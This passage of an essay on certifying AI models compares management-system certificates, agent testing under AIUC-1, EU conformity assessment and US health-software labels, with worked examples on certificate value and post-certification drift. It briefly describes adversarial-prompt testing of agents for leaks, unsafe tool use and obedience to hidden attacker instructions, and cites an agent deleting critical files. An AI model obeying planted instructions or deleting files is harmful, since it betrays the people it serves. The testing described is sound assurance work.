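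The reports could still help indirectly. A developer that ignores its own release rules for dangerous abilities may also be careless about ordinary quality, so the office might reasonably prefer one with a clean report. But this is a guess about the company's habits, and nobody has shown that developers with better audit results make models with lower failure rates. Under the White House accord, the office may not even see the reports, because the auditors submit them to a committee of the developer's own board.

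Most audits deliberately leave out everyday mistakes. Brundage and colleagues propose that audits cover unintended behaviour, such as an agent permanently deleting critical files, but they concentrate on serious harm. When they compared their risk categories with 300 recorded AI incidents, they set aside incidents without very significant harm, such as a machine learning book with invented citations.

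*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a method closer to what the office needs. Assessors examine one AI system in the organisation that uses it, interview the people responsible at each stage, and grade both the process and its results. Such an assessment could find that nobody at the office checks the schedules at the back of contracts. Its conclusions would apply to that office's use of the model, so another firm couldn't assume they held for its own.

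An auditor could also verify a failure rate that a vendor advertises for a particular use. Suppose a vendor says its model omits fewer than 1 in 1,000 liability clauses when it summarizes contracts. The auditor could run 3,000 new, randomly chosen contracts through the product that customers use and have lawyers check the summaries. At 15 minutes a summary and $200 an hour, the checking would cost $150,000, half the lowest estimate for a level 1 audit. If the lawyers found no omissions, the claim would hold with 95% confidence for that version of the product and that kind of contract.

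## What a certificate says about a model and what it leaves out

An independent certifier could turn the lawyers' check of 3,000 contract summaries into a certificate. A useful one would have six parts:

- the object: one assistant, with its version and settings;
- the standard: fewer than 1 omitted liability clause in 1,000;
- the certifier's name;
- the evidence: 3,000 randomly chosen contracts and no omissions;
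- the date of the test;
- the conditions for withdrawal, such as a new version of the model.

A certificate that doesn't name a model version can remain in use after the model it covers has been replaced, and one that doesn't describe its evidence might be based on a questionnaire. None of the four schemes below produces a certificate like the one above.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 | EU AI Act | US health-software certification |
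|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | A company's way of managing AI | One AI agent or product | One high-risk AI system | Health-record software |
| Who decides | An outside certifier | AIUC, after an outside audit | Often the system's own maker | A government-authorised certifier |
| Main evidence | Documents, interviews and sampled records | Code, logs and simulated attacks | The maker's technical file | Product tests and disclosures |
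| Rechecks | Every year, with renewal after three | Every quarter | After a substantial modification | When the criteria change or problems appear |

### A certificate for how a company works

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard, published in December 2023, for managing AI inside an organisation. A company that wants a certificate has to write an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess its systems' risks and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. The standard also lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from. The company can leave some of them out if it explains why.

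The certifier reads the company's documents, then interviews staff and samples records to see whether people follow them. The standard sets no maximum failure rate. A company could pass with a model that drops 2% of liability clauses if it had assessed that risk, accepted it and recorded the decision.

Anthropic received such a certificate in January 2025 from Schellman, the firm that Desai runs. The server faults described earlier began that August, while the certificate was in force. The standard requires a company to investigate and correct problems, which Anthropic did, so the faults don't show that Schellman made a mistake. But a user could not have told from the certificate whether such faults would occur.

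Certificates for procedures have the advantage of going out of date slowly. *AI Certification* (Schuett, 2021), a summary of a paper Schuett wrote with Peter Cihon and two other researchers, recommends emphasising human and institutional factors because these change less than the technology does. This emphasis also explains why such a certificate reveals so little about any particular model.

### A certificate for an AI agent

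AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which also arranges insurance for AI agents. It covers "a specific AI system or product", according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Ada*, an entry for a company that makes customer-service agents. Reliability is one of its six subjects, along with security, safety, privacy, accountability and governance.

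An auditor reviews the agent's code, configuration and logs, and then the agent must handle thousands of adversarial prompts, which are requests designed to make it fail. Sensiba, an audit firm that sells this work, calls AIUC-1 the only certification for agents that requires both the review and the testing. The tests check for invented facts, data leaks, unsafe use of tools and obedience to an attacker's hidden instructions. The developer fixes the faults found, and the auditor sends its report to AIUC, which issues the certificate. Testers then attack the agent again every quarter. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop the standard, lets certified companies display a badge in its public registry.

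This is much closer to what the office needs, because someone runs the product and looks for failures, although documents alone can be enough for some of the requirements on safety and social harm. But adversarial prompts are not a random sample of anyone's work, so an agent that fails on 1% of them might drop liability clauses from 0.1% of ordinary contracts, or from 5%. Once a developer has fixed the faults that a set of prompts exposed, a retest with the same prompts would reveal little, so the quarterly tests need new prompts to be informative.

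AIUC writes the standard and issues the certificates, and it gains when more companies want one. But its insurance business gives it a reason to certify carefully, since certified agents that keep failing would lead to expensive claims. Desai reports that AIUC and a professional body for accountants now offer the certificate together with SOC 2, a widely used examination of a company's security and related controls, so a buyer can learn something about both the agent and the company that runs it.

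### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU AI Act will require a conformity assessment, a check against the act's requirements before sale, for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems used in hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. A contract assistant in a commercial office would not normally count. A general-purpose model would not count by itself either, but it would as part of a tool that ranks job applicants.

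Who carries out the assessment depends on the use:

- For most stand-alone uses, including hiring and credit, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market under its name) assesses its own system and signs a declaration.
- For biometric systems such as face recognition, the provider can choose between assessing itself and using an outside assessor, called a notified body, if it has applied the official technical standards in full. Without such standards it has to use the notified body, under the rule that Springlex's *Article 43 Conformity assessment* (2024) reproduces.
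- For AI in products such as medical devices, the assessment follows the existing rules for the product, which often require a notified body.

Self-assessment has some value. The provider has to keep a technical file that regulators can inspect, and the instructions for users must state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. An employer that buys a hiring tool would therefore get an accuracy figure, which ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't provide. However, the act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider is the first to judge what is appropriate.

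As with European vehicle approval, the assessment comes before sale, so the rule on later changes is important. A change is a "substantial modification" and requires a new assessment if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the act or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, if the maker of the hiring tool replaces the underlying model with a newer version that makes the tool fall short of the act's accuracy requirement, and the original assessment didn't provide for this, the maker needs a new assessment. If the original assessment described such replacements and how the maker would test each one, the maker may not need a new one. Neither case covers unannounced changes by the model's host, because the maker of the tool can't assess a change it doesn't know about.

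These obligations do not apply yet. Most were due in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on July 27 moved the start to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, so providers would have had to prove compliance without them. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) also mentions delays in setting up national arrangements for conformity assessment. The European Commission must now request standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains.

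Systems already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until their design changes significantly. Cooley says this exemption applies to a whole type and model, not to each copy. An employer could therefore buy a hiring tool in 2029 that has never been assessed, if the provider first sold it in 2027 and has not significantly changed its design since. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

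### Disclosure in US health software

The US government runs a voluntary certification programme for health-record software. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based doctors use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, developers whose certified software includes a predictive tool, such as an alert for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), have had to give users 31 facts about the tool. These include who paid for it, which patients it is for, what data it learned from and how well it performs, as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports. The California Attorney General (2026) compared these disclosures to a nutrition label.

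A poor tool can meet this requirement if its developer describes it accurately. The label still helps a hospital that knows which facts to check. The required facts include external validation, according to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026), so a hospital can see whether anyone outside the company has tested the tool. University of Michigan researchers ran such a test in 2021 on a widely used sepsis alert from the software company Epic. Using their own hospital's records, they found that it had missed 67% of the patients with sepsis.

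The disclosure rule is still in force as of December 5, 2026, but it ends on December 28, when a final rule issued in October by ONC, the responsible agency, takes effect, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. ONC had proposed dropping 34 of the programme's 60 criteria but dropped only 14, according to Vaidya (2026), in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. The final rule still removes the AI labels, according to Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. Developers' duty to manage the risks of these tools also ends on December 28.

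Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the labels, compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination. The essay concedes the first point but argues that the label's real readers were the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. This is persuasive, since one careful reader on a purchasing committee can protect thousands of patients. Many of the tools also fall outside the FDA's review. Hospitals can still demand the same facts in their contracts, but a small clinic will have less power to insist.

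### How much a certificate is worth

The paper that Schuett summarises treats certification as a remedy for the information asymmetry in Akerlof's market for used cars. Buyers who can't judge a model rely on someone who can, and vendors have a reason to improve because customers will notice the certificate. The researchers found seven active or proposed schemes in 2020, two of which were courses for people. They wrote that certification is no panacea. How well it works depends on which models pass and which vendors apply.

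Suppose that 400 of 1,000 models are good, and that 95% of the good models that apply for a certificate pass, as do 30% of the bad ones. If every vendor applies, 380 good models and 180 bad ones get certificates, so the probability that a certified model is good is 380/560, or 0.68. If all the bad models apply but only half the good ones do, 190 good models and 180 bad ones get certificates, and the probability falls to 0.51.

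In general, let q be the share of models that are good. Let a₁ and a₂ be the shares of good and bad models whose vendors apply, and let s₁ and s₂ be their chances of passing. Bayes' rule gives

chance that a certified model is good = q·a₁·s₁ / [q·a₁·s₁ + (1 − q)·a₂·s₂]

| Share of good models whose vendors apply | Chance that a certified model is good | Chance that an uncertified model is good |
|---|---|---|
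| All | 68% | 5% |
| Half | 51% | 33% |
| A quarter | 35% | 42% |

In the bottom row, a buyer would do better to avoid certified models. A certificate is evidence that a model is good only if good models receive it at a higher rate than bad ones (a₁·s₁ > a₂·s₂). With these pass rates, that requires at least 32% of the good models to apply. A vendor with a strong reputation may see little point in paying for a certificate, while an untrusted vendor has much to gain from one.

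A stricter test can make up for this. Suppose a good model drops 1% of clauses and a bad model drops 5%. A test of 50 contracts that allows one failure would pass 91% of good models and 28% of bad ones, close to the rates above. A test of 200 contracts that allows four failures would pass 95% of good models and under 3% of bad ones. With the larger test, a certified model would have a 92% chance of being good even if only half the good models applied. Passing more of the good applicants helps far less. If every good model passed and 30% of bad ones still did, the 68% in the top row would rise only to 69%.

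### Online trust seals

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, checked this reasoning against real certificates. Websites could pay the company TRUSTe for a privacy seal to show visitors. To find out which sites deserved trust, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a firm whose advisory board he sat on. Its software gave every web form it found a different email address and counted the junk mail each address received. It also installed programs from the sites on separate virtual computers and scanned for spyware.

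Among about half a million popular sites, 94.6% of those with a TRUSTe seal were trustworthy, compared with 97.5% of those without one. Untrustworthy sites were about 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to have the seal, so the seal failed the condition in the formula. The result held when Edelman controlled for traffic and site type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which had more ways to be untrustworthy. But the absolute difference was small, and nearly all certified sites were trustworthy.

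Edelman connects the result to the way TRUSTe worked. TRUSTe relied mostly on applicants' descriptions of themselves, charged them up to $7,999 a year, and reportedly withdrew only two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything. BBBOnLine's stricter seal did better, with 284 of the 287 sites in the data that had it being trustworthy, but the difference could be due to chance. BBBOnLine's reviews were slow, and it later closed the scheme to new applicants.

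TRUSTe (2006) rejected the findings, replying that 12% of applicants failed and that every site it certified had first had to change something. Both claims can be true alongside Edelman's numbers, because a 12% failure rate won't remove many bad sites if they apply unusually often. The required changes may have improved the certified sites, but a comparison with uncertified sites can't measure that benefit. TRUSTe's standard also covered privacy and set no limit on email volume or unwanted software. That is a fair defence of TRUSTe, but visitors probably thought the seal covered more than it did.

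Edelman suggests that worthless certificates can last until buyers recognize them, which may be slow because a seal's early, reputable members lead buyers to trust the later ones. The untrustworthy share of TRUSTe's members did grow, from none of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. However, he judged the earlier members by their recent behaviour, and some of them may have changed since they were certified.

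### Certification, minimum standards and liability

Even an honest certificate may fail to attract good models. *AI as a Credence Good* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model in which two competing firms each choose whether to offer a low-quality or a high-quality AI model. The high-quality model makes fewer errors but is slower and costs more to provide. A firm that offers it can buy a certificate, but only some users can interpret the certificate.

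In an invented example, a vendor has 1,000 users, and an upgrade would cost it $2 a month for each user who gets the better model. Users who understand the certificate would pay $5 a month more for that model, and the rest would pay nothing extra. The certificate itself costs $1,200 a month. If 300 users understand it, the vendor earns $3 from each after the upgrade cost, or $900 in total, and loses $300 a month. It therefore keeps selling the cheaper model, even though many users would be better off with the other one. The paper calls this a quality trap.

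Three policies can help, but *AI as a Credence Good* concludes that they are not interchangeable. A standard label that 500 users understood would bring in $1,500, enough to pay for the certificate. Under a liability rule, if the vendor paid compensation averaging $2 per user for the cheaper model's errors, upgrading the 300 users would be worth $5 per user to the vendor instead of $3, or $1,500 in total. A minimum quality standard would take the cheaper model off the market regardless of what users understand, but a student who only wants the gist of a lease would then be unable to buy it.

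The result depends on strong assumptions. There are only two firms and two quality levels, and certificates are always truthful, which leaves out the problem Edelman found. The model is also static, so firms can't build a reputation over time or change their AI models after certification. The result is most useful as an argument that accurate certificates aren't enough if few buyers can read them.

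### Models that change after certification

The most damaging objection to certifying AI models is probably that they can change after testing. In the monitoring study described earlier, researchers found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If such changes arrive at random, an endpoint has a 19% chance of at least one within three months of a test, 58% within a year and 92% within three years. Most changes may be harmless, but the certificate's holder doesn't always know which ones are.

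An expiry date limits how long a certificate can stay wrong after a model gets worse. If the model gets worse at a random moment and the retest catches it, the certificate will have been wrong for about six weeks on average with quarterly tests and six months with yearly ones. But repeating the lawyers' check of 3,000 summaries every quarter would cost $600,000 a year. It would be cheaper to retest when automatic monitoring detects a change. Tracking an endpoint's token probabilities, as in that study, can do this at very little cost. Many endpoints don't reveal these probabilities, so a certifier might have to make access to them a condition of the certificate.

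Records from ordinary use can also reveal problems after certification. Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, is testing AI that screens requests for treatment. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Its figures come from records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit. The clinicians approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Some of those may have been doubtful cases that the AI was right to refer to clinicians, but investigating this requires a record of both decisions.

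### Small vendors and paid certifiers

Certification can favour large vendors, since a $150,000 test is a minor expense for them but might exceed a start-up's whole testing budget. The EU's amending law gives some relief to firms with fewer than 750 staff and limited turnover or assets. According to Orrick, they can use simplified documents, which notified bodies must accept, and they face lower caps on penalties. But small firms still have to test as many contracts as large ones to prove the same failure rate. A certifier could offer weaker claims at lower prices. Checking 300 summaries without finding an omission would cost $15,000 and support a claim that the omission rate is below 1%, which might satisfy many buyers.

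Vendors usually pay their certifiers, so certifiers face the same temptation to be lenient as auditors. Accreditation can keep out incompetent or biased certifiers, but it doesn't make a vague standard stricter.

### False comfort

A certificate can make buyers worse off even when it is accurate. Suppose the office's current assistant drops the clause from 2% of its 500 summaries a year, and staff who check every summary catch nine of the ten omissions. The office then switches to a certified assistant that drops it from only 1%, and the staff stop checking. The new assistant makes half as many errors, but five reach the files each year instead of one.

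Desai warns that customers may mistake limited findings for a broader endorsement, and wants reports to state what the assessor did and did not examine. A public statement of scope would let the office see that a certificate covers, for example, a customer-service agent's resistance to attack and has no bearing on liability clauses, but it would not help anyone who looks only at the badge. TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications, while quoting a customer in its marketing who said the seal had "built confidence" among visitors.
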